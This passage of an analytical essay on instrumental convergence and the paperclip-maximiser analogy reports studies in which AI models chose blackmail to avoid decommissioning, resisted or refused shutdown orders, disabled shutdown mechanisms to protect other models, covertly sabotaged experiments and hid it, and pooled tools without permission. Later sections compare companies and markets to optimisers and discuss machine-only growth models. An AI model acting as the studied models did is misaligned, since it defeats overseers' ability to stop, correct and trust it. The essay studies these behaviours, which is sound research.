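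The written reasoning in such runs can closely resemble Omohundro's argument. In one, a model assigned the goal of serving American interests wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so" and chose blackmail. But a model trained on many texts about dangerous AI could write that sentence by imitating an AI in a story.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study of the cause, concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats. When the model had to act as an agent, the study concluded, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in that story to behave. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training an experimental model on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about well-behaved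 AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

The effect of the name is the stronger evidence for their explanation, because the practical reasons for sabotage were the same under every name. The retraining result mainly shows that good examples help, which does not mean that a lack of them caused the sabotage.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that some ways of teaching good behaviour worked better than others. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three scenarios. Training it on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

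### Orders to stop

In another 2025 experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown and answered more problems 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over literally everything else.

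Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the instructions were ambiguous. When a model is told to finish its maths and also to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. They tried a prompt that gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two OpenAI models then complied every time, even when the prompt added that a newer model would replace them. The models also complied every time if the order came after they had finished the maths.

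This is good evidence that the models did not value survival for its own sake, but much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which predicts the same pattern. Like Gallow's agent fetching milk, a model whose only goal is to finish its maths has a reason to keep running only until it is done.

Clear instructions worked, but people disagree about how reassuring that is. If a sentence in the prompt can override a model's instrumental goals, operators have a simple way to control it. But nobody can list every harmful action that might help with a long task, and an agent that obeys an instruction to allow shutdown might still lie or steal to finish the task. A general instruction could cover unlisted cases. Hoscilowicz's instruction to be open and accept overrides was fairly general and worked well, though only on written answers.

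### Rates in 2026

Agents doing ordinary work seek power in at most a few per cent of tasks, but some recent models misbehave almost every time in scenarios that researchers designed to tempt them.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) provide the best evidence about ordinary work. In *SysAdmin*, they gave seven models a total of 2,800 tasks looking after a computer system and counted actions that gained more access, resources or protection from shutdown than the task required. People checked the cases flagged by the study's judge and confirmed 40, or 1.4% of tasks. No model's rate was above 5.6%. Threatening to terminate models that passed too few tests did not raise the average rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it often started the next task before anyone had assigned it. Azarm and colleagues regard this as confusion rather than strategy.

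Azarm and colleagues' low figures for power-seeking exclude refusals to stop, which they scored separately. When they sent an emergency order to abandon a task, with the correct security code, GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60% to 70%. Claude argued that the order was a trick because it had arrived as an ordinary user's message. A cautious employee might refuse for the same reason, but the agent still does not stop. *SurvAIval* (2026) defines self-preservation more broadly, to include arguing and stalling as well as deceiving people or tampering with the shutdown, so many of these refusals would probably count.

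Agents also rarely misbehave in some tests that give them a reason to. *Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that Gemini models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of runs across 17 simulated jobs that rewarded sabotage, often through overeager role-playing or pursuit of the goal. Kutasov and colleagues report a misbehaviour rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's blackmail test and similar tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with models from several companies, and the models mostly refused to do anything harmful.

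These last results may make the models look better behaved than they are, because the scenarios are public and developers can train against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

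Newer scenarios have produced much higher rates. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Her team gave seven models tasks, such as grading another model's work, that would lead to the other model's shutdown if done honestly. All seven sometimes protected the other model without being asked. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when its past interactions with the other model had been positive. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present, and in 1% when it was alone.

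In their 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues tested twelve models in a fictional AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly, although many interfered openly. The researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce failures and tailored it partly to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results show that such behaviour is possible and repeatable but don't measure how common it is in normal use. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

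Differences in prompts explain some of the differences between studies. *SchemeArena* (2026) found that giving four older models an explicit long-term goal raised their rates of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a goal, to between 74% and 81%. Kahn describes similar work from Google DeepMind, in which removing language that stressed the importance of the goal reduced sabotage and scheming for self-preservation to almost nothing. Such language hardly ever appears in the prompts that businesses use. Song, however, says that her team's prompts didn't contain it either.

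*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined behaviour outside the designed scenarios. It found that hundreds of agents in OpenAI's tests in July 2026 had pooled information and tools without permission, partly because these seemed broadly useful.

### What explains the behaviour

An agent might resist a stop order for any of four main reasons, and each suggests a different change that should make it comply.

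| Explanation | Why the agent resists | What should make it comply |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | It works out that it cannot finish the task after shutdown | Another agent will finish the task equally well |
| Imitation of stories | The situation resembles fiction in which an AI rebels | The same incentives in a dull setting |
| Confused instructions | It cannot tell whether the task or the order comes first | A clear statement of which comes first |
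| Reward for finishing tasks | Its training rewarded it for pushing past obstacles | Training that also rewards stopping |

Confusion explains much of the resistance in the maths experiment, at least for the models that complied once the instructions were clear. It explains little of what Song's team found, since those models had a clear job and did it dishonestly. Instrumental reasoning about the task does not explain that result well either, because protecting another model did not help with the grading. Imitation is one possible explanation. Another is that safety training taught the models to avoid harm and they applied this to other AIs. Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour fits the second explanation best, since it refused openly and called the shutdown unethical. Song says her team does not know the cause.

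An agent that has learned to push past obstacles because it was rewarded for finishing tasks will often act like one that reasons about how to achieve its goal, so the two are hard to tell apart. They would behave differently on a task that is easiest to complete by shutting down. Suppose an agent has to cut a building's electricity use, and the computer it runs on uses more than everything else combined. An agent that reasons from the goal would at least consider turning itself off, while one that has learned to push past obstacles would be more likely to keep itself running and dim the lights.

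The agent's written reasoning can help distinguish between the explanations, but Lynch and colleagues warn that it may not reflect why the agent acted. A safer method is to change one feature of the situation at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. By that standard, the best evidence supports confused instructions in the maths experiment and imitation in Anthropic's scenarios. Neither result rules out instrumental reasoning, and several explanations could apply to a single agent at once.

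The explanations also lead to different expectations about more capable agents. An agent that better understands what people mean should be less confused, but it could also be more effective at instrumental reasoning. Thorstad adds that the task in the maths experiment could not have caused significant harm, so the results are weak evidence about whether an agent would resist shutdown when its actions were leading to a catastrophe.

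Most of these experiments also give the agent its goal in the prompt, whereas the machine in Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story acquires its goal by accident. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which also tests whether agents obey stop orders, acknowledges that agents with harmful goals from training might resist those orders more strongly. It also notes that an agent could get a perfect score by manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop.

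## Companies and markets compared with an optimiser

Researchers give AI agents goals, but nobody has given the AI industry one. Several writers have nonetheless argued that companies, or capitalism as a whole, pursue one thing at the expense of everything else. Their arguments are mainly about the direction that companies or capitalism take.

### Carr's fable

Carr (2026), in *Is AI the Paperclip?*, proposes that Bostrom's story is more convincing as a fable than as a thought experiment. A fable about a talking fox can describe people well, and the paperclip story could likewise be true of people even if nobody ever builds such a machine. Carr reads it as a story "about people making AIs", who obsessively harvest the world's resources to improve those AIs. His most striking example is Elon Musk, who had just announced the merger of his AI company, xAI, into his rocket company, SpaceX, and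 said that putting AI in space was "obviously the only way to scale". Bostrom's machine also expands into space after using up the Earth.

Carr also uses a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. Altman does not say how large the factor is, but if it were ten, a company that started with a £10 million model would have to spend £100 million on the next one, then £1 billion, then £10 billion. The third gain would be no bigger than the first, but it would add £9 billion to the cost of a model instead of £90 million.

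This partly supports Carr's case, because the gains never quite run out. Someone whose only goal was more intelligent AI would always have a use for more resources, like the machine that keeps recounting its paperclips. But for someone with any other goal, the rising cost is a reason to stop.

Altman answers that with two further observations, which Carr leaves out. He says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If the cost of building a model fell equally fast, a constant budget would buy one more gain in intelligence each year. He also says the value of equal gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

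Suppose the £10 million model is worth £20 million. If each gain multiplies the value by 20, the next three models are worth £400 million, £8 billion and £160 billion, and all repay their cost. If each gain only doubles the value, the next model costs £100 million but is worth £40 million, and a sensible investor stops. Altman gives no measurements that show which case is closer to the truth. Still, somebody who cared only about profit could accept his argument, so enormous spending on AI does not in itself indicate monomania.

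### Money that makes more money

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx described a process with no natural end. A weaver who sells cloth to buy bread has finished once she has the bread. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 ends up with more of what he started with, so he has as much reason to begin again as he had the first time. If he reinvests all his money and makes 10% on each round, he nearly doubles it in seven rounds.

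The merchant cares about cotton only because he can sell it. If investors see AI the same way, they will abandon it as soon as something else pays better, whereas Carr's maximisers would not.

Marx also thought that the process undermines itself, and Timcke (2026) applies this part of Marx's theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*. Marx held that only labour creates new value, so profit shrinks relative to investment as machinery replaces workers. Suppose a firm spends £60 on machinery and £40 on wages, and makes a surplus of £40, which is a 40% rate of profit. If it needs £160 of machinery for the same wages and surplus, the rate falls to 20%.

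Timcke's main practical point does not depend on the premise that only labour creates value, which most economists reject. Unlike a paperclip machine, an AI company needs paying customers. It spends a great deal upfront to train a model and can recover the money only from people who pay to use it. If they pay too little, the investment fails, however impressive the model is.

Blakeley (2026), in *We didn't choose AI. Capital did*, argues that a few very large companies and the people who control them decided to put $1 trillion into AI instead of housing, new drugs or renewable energy. She argues that large companies can ignore short-term profit if they expect wealth and power later, so she rejects the defence that the market sent the money where it was most useful. Her example is Amazon, which investors funded through years of losses because they were betting on a monopoly. She thinks the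 same bet on AI is failing, partly because there are too many competitors. She expects a bust, after which a few very large companies will buy up what is left and the boom will start again.

Blakeley is right that the public did not choose how much to build, but the public does not choose most other private investment either. Her account also differs from Carr's because its investors want monopoly profits and stop investing when they lose hope of them. Her prediction that the boom will resume sounds more like an optimiser returning to its course. But a resumption would be weak evidence for Carr, because investors who return when prices are lower may just want a bargain.

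### Companies as slow machines

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a 2017 talk to a conference of computer hackers, the science fiction writer Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He says companies have goals, act to achieve them and can replace any of their human parts, including the chief executive. Their overt goals vary, from making electric cars to selling life insurance, but they share an implicit goal of generating revenue, because a company that makes no money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one.

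Stross compares revenue to breathing, which suggests a weakness in his argument. Mammals have to breathe, but they do not try to breathe as much as possible. Similarly, a company needs some money to survive but need not maximise it. A family bakery, for example, can last a century without opening a second shop. Stross also moves between maximising revenue and maximising the return to shareholders. These can conflict, since a baker who sells loaves for less than they cost to make may increase revenue while losing money on each one.

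Stross's better example is a whole industry. He says that car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers together are closer to a pure paperclip maximiser than car makers alone. Cars need roads, roads encourage suburbs and people in suburbs need cars. Car companies also lobby for laws that favour driving. This feedback runs across many businesses, and no single one has to plan it. In Stross's example, governments also restrained the industry by making manufacturers fit seat belts and crumple zones. He warns that regulators often come from the industries they regulate, and that new technology can develop faster than the law.

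Musk had described an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Chiang (2017) found it odd that a machine could be so clever and never ask whether its plan was a good idea, but then decided that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them are capable of such insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it.

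This is a fair description of some companies, but it doesn't explain the paperclip machine well. The machine could reconsider its plan, but it would still approve it because it would judge the plan by the number of paperclips. A chief executive can judge a plan by other standards, but she usually doesn't act on them because she fears losing her job or her customers. Removing those pressures would change her behaviour but not the machine's.

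### Competition that nobody controls

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) is about that fear. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander begins with an Allen Ginsberg poem that blames the evils of modern life on Moloch, an ancient demon. Alexander himself blames what he calls a multipolar trap. When people compete for one thing, a competitor can gain by sacrificing something else that everyone values, and the others must then do the same or lose.

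Suppose two firms each earn £10 million a year, and running a new data centre would cost £3 million a year. If only one firm builds a data centre, it takes £6 million a year of its rival's earnings, leaving it with £13 million after running costs and the rival with £4 million. If both build, neither takes anything from the other and each earns £7 million. Each firm therefore earns more by building, whatever its rival does. When both build, the industry grows even though neither firm wanted it to, and each earns £3 million a year less than if neither had built.

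In this example, competition drives expansion only while a data centre costs less than the business it can capture. If a data centre cost £7 million a year, a firm that built alone would earn only £9 million, so neither firm would build. The result is also not the work of a single mind. In a passage quoted in the summary *Notes From Moloch*, Alexander explains that imagining the system as an agent helps to show how far it is from being one.

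*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to a future in which AI can do most human work. It argues that the economy serves people fairly well today because it depends on them. People earn money because employers need their work, and businesses serve them to earn that money. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI takes over the work, people lose both their wages and their influence over what the economy produces. Firms that resist using AI lose business to firms that adopt it. At the extreme, almost all economic activity could go into things like computing infrastructure, without any AI having planned it.

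In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who dislike what is happening can organise, vote and go on strike, and he thinks a large social conflict is more likely than a smooth decline. He also points out that expectations can change the outcome, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail.

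Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance, but he overstates how much Kulveit and colleagues ignore it. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Neither paper measures whether that influence would outweigh the resistance, which depends on the particular country and its laws.

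### Why rivals with different aims build the same thing

The best version of the comparison applies instrumental convergence to organisations instead of single agents. Compute is useful for almost any aim a company or state might have, so organisations have a reason to build it even if they share no goal and none of them is obsessed with a single aim.

The stated aims differ widely, but more compute would help with all of them. Musk says he wants to understand the universe. Altman says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. An advertising company may only want to know which of its users own a dog. Jedlička describes an American government that sees AI as critical to continued military dominance, and a Chinese state that funds it partly for military purposes.

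This explains why so many organisations build at once without any conspiracy, and why changing one organisation's mission might make little difference. It could even explain why people who fear AI build it. Chiang recalls that Musk called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation in 2017. By 2026, Musk was planning to put AI in orbit. He may have changed his mind, but someone who still thought AI dangerous could also decide to own some of it if he believed it was coming anyway.

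Companies have to buy compute with money, which is useful for even more aims, so general usefulness alone is a better reason to hold cash than to build data centres. A company with £1 billion in the bank can buy chips next year, hire staff or return the cash to its shareholders. If it spends the money on chips now, it can use them, rent them out or sell them for less as they age.

The argument needs one more premise to explain the building: that compute will earn more than it costs, or that waiting is dangerous. Waiting is dangerous if chips and electricity are scarce and rivals may take them all. With that premise the argument is convincing, but it also implies that the rush will slow if chips become plentiful, rivals pull back and returns disappoint. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would buy more chips if they became cheaper, whatever its rivals did.

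### Flint's test

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimiser in the broad sense more exactly and calls it an optimising system. Its target states must be few compared with the starting states from which it reaches them. Builders with a plan, food and materials qualify, because if you knock down a wall during the night, they rebuild it the next day. A satellite does not qualify, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

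Flint's test covers the whole system, including whatever keeps it going, such as the builders' food. For AI, that includes the customers, lenders, chip factories and power stations as well as the AI companies. The industry could pass the test while depending completely on outside money, because the people who supply that money count as part of the system. A pass would be evidence that the system moves in a particular direction, but not that AI investment sustains itself.

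The target would be an ever larger amount of AI, with no upper limit. Flint allows for such a target when he counts a person working to get rich, together with the surrounding economy, as an optimising system, even though a bank balance can always grow.

The harder requirement is robustness, meaning the range and size of disturbances the system can absorb. If one AI company closed, others would probably hire its staff and buy its chips. If one town banned data centres, companies could build in the next. These are small disturbances. Investors withdrawing their money would affect the whole industry, so the market fall of November 2026 is a better test of robustness than the failure of a single firm.

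Even then, continued building may reflect only past commitments rather than the pursuit of a goal. A company that has signed contracts and poured the foundations may finish a data centre that it would not start today. New projects started after a real halt would be better evidence of a goal.

Flint also asks how easily a small change could give a system a different target. You can redirect a robot by altering a few memory cells, but you would have to alter the genes in all of a tree's cells to change the shape of its leaves. Replacing one chief executive redirects only one company, so in this respect the AI industry looks more like the tree. But a lasting fall in what customers will pay would affect every company at once, and could shift investment into housing or railways without changing anyone's goals. Such a shift would suggest that the system's target had been returns all along.

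*Defining optimization* notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of an optimising system, and that even a good one might not settle real cases. A reviewer of Flint's essay adds that his definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that requirement, the reviewer argues, a list of optimisers would have to include infectious bacteria and runaway global warming, although these need very different remedies from dangerous AI. Companies meet the stricter standard better than trees do. A company that cannot get planning permission may try another country, a new law or outer space, though the market as a whole does not make such plans.

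### Four possible targets

Critics and defenders of the comparison often disagree because they have different targets in mind. The target could be AI itself, profit, beating rivals or what customers want. A company's reaction to some disturbances would depend on which target it had.

| Target | AI loses money and will not recover | All rivals stop building | Customers want less AI but cannot avoid paying for it |
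|---|---|---|---|
| AI itself | Builds until the money runs out | Keeps building | Keeps building |
| Profit | Stops | Builds only what pays | Keeps building if it pays |
| Beating rivals | Builds while rivals do | Stops once safely ahead | Builds while rivals do |
| What customers want | Builds only what customers still want | Builds enough for the rivals' customers too | Builds less |

During a boom, AI seems likely to be profitable, rivals are building and customers are buying, so all four targets lead to the same behaviour. We therefore cannot infer from the scale of the spending which target is driving it. Carr's fable applies only if AI itself is the target. Marx's merchant and Blakeley's investors seek profit, while the firms in Alexander's trap have to keep up with their rivals.

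Kulveit and colleagues use a coffee example to show why companies usually profit by giving customers what they want. The exception is when a company can make money without pleasing anyone. Stross says that companies sometimes manipulate their surroundings to keep money coming in regardless. A firm would be doing this if it lobbied for a law requiring every school to buy its chatbot.

Stross concedes that existing companies, unlike the imaginary paperclip machine, have multiple agendas, including their overt goal, profit, new markets and the wishes of whoever is in charge. An executive who hopes to build superintelligence may need the approval of a finance director who does not share that goal. Their disagreement would become apparent only once AI was no longer expected to be profitable.

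### Profit, prices and separate actors

The Honest Sorcerer, who has worked in manufacturing for 20 years, thinks the original story is absurd. *The AI Takeover Has Arrived* (2026) argues that companies seek profits, not paperclips, so nobody would build a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. A reader commented that the story is about a machine gaining ever more capability and power to serve whatever goal it has. The comment describes Bostrom's machine correctly, but it does not show that a profit-seeking company would keep expanding.

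A better reply comes from an interviewee in Salon (2026), who says that when a company stops growing, investors revalue its shares at a fraction of the old price. Suppose a company pays its shareholders £10 million a year and they require a return of 10%. The company is worth £100 million if investors expect the payments to stay the same for ever, and £200 million if they expect them to grow by 5% a year. A company that loses its growth prospects can therefore lose half its value even if its current profit is unchanged, so managers who own shares have a strong reason to find something new to build.

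But investors in this example pay for growth in profits, not in the number of data centres. If the company spends £10 million on a project that adds £500,000 a year to its payments, the project adds only £5 million to its value. The reply therefore works best when investors cannot yet tell good projects from bad ones. The interviewee also says that the need to keep growing gives successful technology companies a reason to exaggerate what they will do next.

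The Honest Sorcerer also argues that prices would stop a paperclip machine. If it flooded the market, the price of paperclips would fall and the machine's owner would go bankrupt. Its purchases would raise the price of metal, and suppliers might refuse to deliver.

Altman would reply that lower prices lead to much more use. Suppose customers buy a million tasks at £1 each, and a better model then cuts the price to 10p by using a tenth of the compute. If they now buy 20 million tasks, both their spending and the compute needed double. If they buy only five million, both fall by half. Falling prices can therefore either encourage building or stop it, depending on how much more people buy.

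Prices are also a slow check. Low prices stop companies from building new data centres, but companies will usually keep existing ones running as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity, staff and repairs, even if they will never recover the cost of construction. Blakeley therefore expects compute to become extremely cheap after the bust, with too many data centres and too few customers.

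The remaining objection is that an industry of competing companies is not one agent. Flint would answer that an optimising system need not have a part that does the optimising. No part of a tree directs its growth, yet a tree cut down at the base may grow a new trunk. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests seeing firms and markets as nested levels of optimisation. A firm can plan centrally and badly for years, but the market outside it eventually removes firms that cannot pay their bills.

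This answers the objection to the word "optimiser", but it doesn't justify the comparison with the paperclip machine. The machine would protect its goal, anticipate threats and act on a single plan. Competing companies undercut each other's prices, poach each other's staff and lobby for opposite laws, and none can commit the others to expansion. In one respect this makes an industry harder to stop than a machine, because it has no single off switch and each company can say that its rivals would carry on without it. But the outer level that the essay describes selects firms that can cover their costs, so firms that build more AI have an advantage only while doing so is profitable.

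### What an analogy can establish

Chiang concluded from his comparison that fears of superintelligence are genuine but reflect technologists' failure to see moderation as a virtue, so that Silicon Valley had created "a devil in their own image". Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that companies and future machines may resemble each other, because both are non-human optimisers that can know what people value without caring about it. But he does not think this makes the machines any less likely, just as a fusion power plant's resemblance to a star is no reason to think such plants will never exist.

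Alexander adds that a clever writer can find resemblances anywhere. His mock example is that physicists like Einstein imagined black holes because they themselves sucked in money that might have gone to the humanities. He also notes that the fear of superintelligence did not begin with Silicon Valley billionaires, since Bostrom was a professor at Oxford. Some of Alexander's readers defended Chiang by saying that his real subject was capitalism, and that he used the machine only to make its faults easier to see. That is a fair reading of much of the essay, but it does not support Chiang's claim about where the fears come from.

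The same reasoning applies to Carr. Evidence that companies behave like paperclip maximisers would not make Bostrom's machine more likely, and Carr could be right about companies even if nobody ever builds the machine. The fable suggests what to look for, such as spending that no longer serves any other purpose, but it is not evidence that such spending exists. An analogy is stronger when the two things share a mechanism as well as an appearance, and here some mechanisms match more closely than others. Companies, like the machine, have a reason to gather resources that would help with many goals. But the machine protects its goal, whereas a company's owners can sell the company, replace its managers or move it into another business, and they often do so when it stops making money.

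## Growth models of machines that build machines

Companies usually stop expanding when their customers stop paying, but the customers don't have to be people. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. Alexander then replaces these people one at a time. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, a program runs the company and an automated fund owns it. The batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each of the early replacements is a sensible way to increase profit. If this happened everywhere, the economy could go on building mines, roads and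 robots for ever without producing anything for people.

His smallest version has two companies. One uses mining robots to make steel, and the other uses steel to make mining robots. They could keep trading even if nobody else wanted either product.

Alexander doubts that this would happen on purpose. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain should end with a human customer. A rich person could pay for a closed loop, but he can't see why anyone would want to. Someone whose goal was AI itself, like the people in Carr's fable, might want one. He also thinks people would remain the final shareholders, but adds "is this right?". A loop might still arise by accident. If a hundred layers of companies lie between a mine and its final customers, and each layer serves the next slightly wrongly, the mine could end up doing something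 no customer wants. His real-world example is two pricing programs that reacted to each other and drove the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. A loop that makes steel, unlike one that only raises prices, needs ore, energy and land.

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Whether two such companies could keep each other going depends on how much each uses and produces. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general answer in the 1930s, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). In his model, each production process turns some goods into others in fixed proportions, so doubling the inputs doubles the outputs. Land and labour are available without limit. Workers consume only the necessities of life, which count as an input like any other, and all remaining income goes back into production.

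Suppose a robot mines 9 tonnes of steel in a year and then wears out, and a factory takes a year to turn 4 tonnes of steel into a robot. An economy that starts with 4 robots and 24 tonnes of steel has 6 robots and 36 tonnes a year later, and 9 robots and 54 tonnes the year after that. Robots and steel both grow by 50% a year. Other proportions do worse. With 4 robots and only 12 tonnes, the economy would have only 3 robots after a year, and its steel output would fall the year after.

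Von Neumann proved that economies with any number of goods have a maximum rate of steady expansion, which equals the interest rate. In the example, a robot is worth 6 tonnes of steel. The mining company pays 6 tonnes for a robot and gets 9 tonnes a year later, while the robot maker spends 4 tonnes and gets a robot worth 6. Both earn 50%. So ordinary prices can guide separate companies to the fastest possible expansion, even if none of them is aiming for it. But von Neumann assumes that the owners reinvest everything, without explaining why they would. If they consumed part of the surplus, the economy would grow more slowly.

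A closed loop can also shrink. If each robot mined only 3 tonnes, 4 robots would produce 12 tonnes, enough for 3 new robots, and the economy would shrink by about 13% a year. Von Neumann's equations allow for this because a set of processes does not necessarily produce more than it uses.

Economists have disagreed about the value of von Neumann's model. Richard Goodwin dismissed it in the late 1930s as mere mathematical ingenuity, but later considered this the greatest intellectual mistake of his career, according to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, defend the model against the charge of being "not very good economics", but point out that scarcity plays no role in it. They quote David Ricardo, who wrote in 1814 that profits would never fall if Britain could attach new fertile land to its island with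 every addition to its capital. Von Neumann's model in effect assumes that such land is always available.

### The simplest case

The arithmetic is easier with only one good, a machine that builds machines. Let $K$ be the number of machines, $A$ the number that each can build in a year, $s$ the share of output that the owners reinvest, and $d$ the share of machines that wears out. Then:

$$\text{growth rate} = \frac{sAK - dK}{K} = sA - d$$

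Suppose 100 machines each produce half a machine a year, and a fifth of the machines wear out annually. If the owners reinvest 90% of the 50 units of output, they add 45 machines and lose 20, so the stock grows 25% to 125. If they reinvest 50%, they add 25 and lose 20, so it grows 5%. At 40%, they only replace the machines that wear out. After twenty years, they would have about 8,700 machines if they reinvested 90% each year and about 265 if they reinvested 50%.

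Real economies have not grown this way, because machines need workers. Suppose a fixed workforce with $K$ machines produces 5 times the square root of $K$, and the owners reinvest 40% of output but lose a fifth of their machines each period. With 25 machines, output is 25, so they add 10 machines and lose 5. With 100 machines, output is 50, so they add 20 and lose 20, and growth stops. This constant level of capital is called a steady state. If the owners reinvested 90%, growth would still stop, at about 506 machines.

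In their review of such models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain that this limit disappears once machines can replace workers. Each new machine then adds labour as well as capital, and the simple formula applies again. If machines also improve, growth speeds up. With 90% reinvestment, raising output per machine from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7 raises the growth rate from 25% to 34% and then 43%. This growth is explosive because the rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

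Machines would not need to do every job for the loop to sustain itself. In one special case that Trammell and Korinek describe, machines build machines without help, but making consumer goods still takes workers. If machines contributed a third of the value of those goods and the number of machines grew 25% a year, consumption would grow only about 8% a year.

Robots also would not have to get cheaper, because if wages rise while the cost of a robot stays the same, robots eventually cost less than workers. For example, if a robot that could do any job cost £200,000 a year and a worker earned £40,000, wages growing at 2% a year would reach the robot's cost in about 81 years. This assumes that such a robot exists at some price. On that assumption, Trammell and Korinek think a period of rapid growth will probably arrive at some point, even if nothing in today's economic data suggests that it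 is close.

### An economy without human buyers

The economist Anton Korinek, who now works at the Anthropic Institute, has made the most direct argument that an economy could do without human customers. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes people and machines in the same terms, whereas textbooks treat people as consumers who supply labour and machines as objects that receive investment. People absorb food, machines absorb electricity and spare parts, and both supply work. Either group grows if it absorbs more than it needs to maintain itself, and shrinks if it absorbs less. The equations are the same whether the absorbed goods are called consumption or investment.

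The demand for goods can therefore come from machines. A machine's work earns income, which can buy electricity and repairs from other machines. Korinek calls it a fallacy that the economy needs humans to provide demand. In a second talk that year, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, he added that absorbing resources requires neither consciousness nor a soul, and gave computer viruses as an example.

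His equations can show what such an economy would look like. Suppose there are 300 units of land, and output is the square root of land multiplied by work. Each person does 1 unit of work, each machine does 4, and each person or machine needs 1 unit of output a year to maintain itself. The economy can then settle into any of these arrangements, among others:

| Arrangement | People | Machines | Output |
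|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| People own all the land | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Machines own all the land | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

In the last row, every machine has the inputs it needs and all the output is sold, but no humans are alive. This row also has the most output, so a large economy is not necessarily good for people.

Which row applies depends on who owns the land. When people own it, competition from machines reduces a person's wage to a quarter of a unit, which is not enough to live on. The 400 people earn 100 units in wages and receive another 300 in rent. The machines earn 200 units, all of which goes to their upkeep. Korinek offers two readings of this arrangement, both consistent with the equations. Either people own the machines, or the machines are free but have nothing left after upkeep. If machines acquired the land, people would lose the rent they need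 to live.

He goes on to ask what happens if machines keep getting more productive. People's wages and numbers then fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- people keep all the land and other scarce resources
- machines have no use for the scarce resources that people's necessities require
- machines cannot do without some good that only human labour can produce

In his model, as in that of the economist Thomas Malthus, the population grows until people have just enough to live on. Populations in rich countries do not grow this way, so a small population that owned the land would probably end up rich. The numbers in the table would then be different, but ownership would matter just as much.

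An industry of machines could manage without outside buyers and still have human owners, who could spend the surplus on yachts or reinvest it. So even if people are the final shareholders, as Alexander suggests, machines could trade mainly with one another, though people would still be able to stop them. Korinek lists several ways that machines might get resources of their own, including greater patience, higher productivity and brute force. His argument shows that a machine-only economy could function, but not that anyone would build one. In a later lecture, *The economics of transformative AI* (2025), he says he does not think it is what we want.

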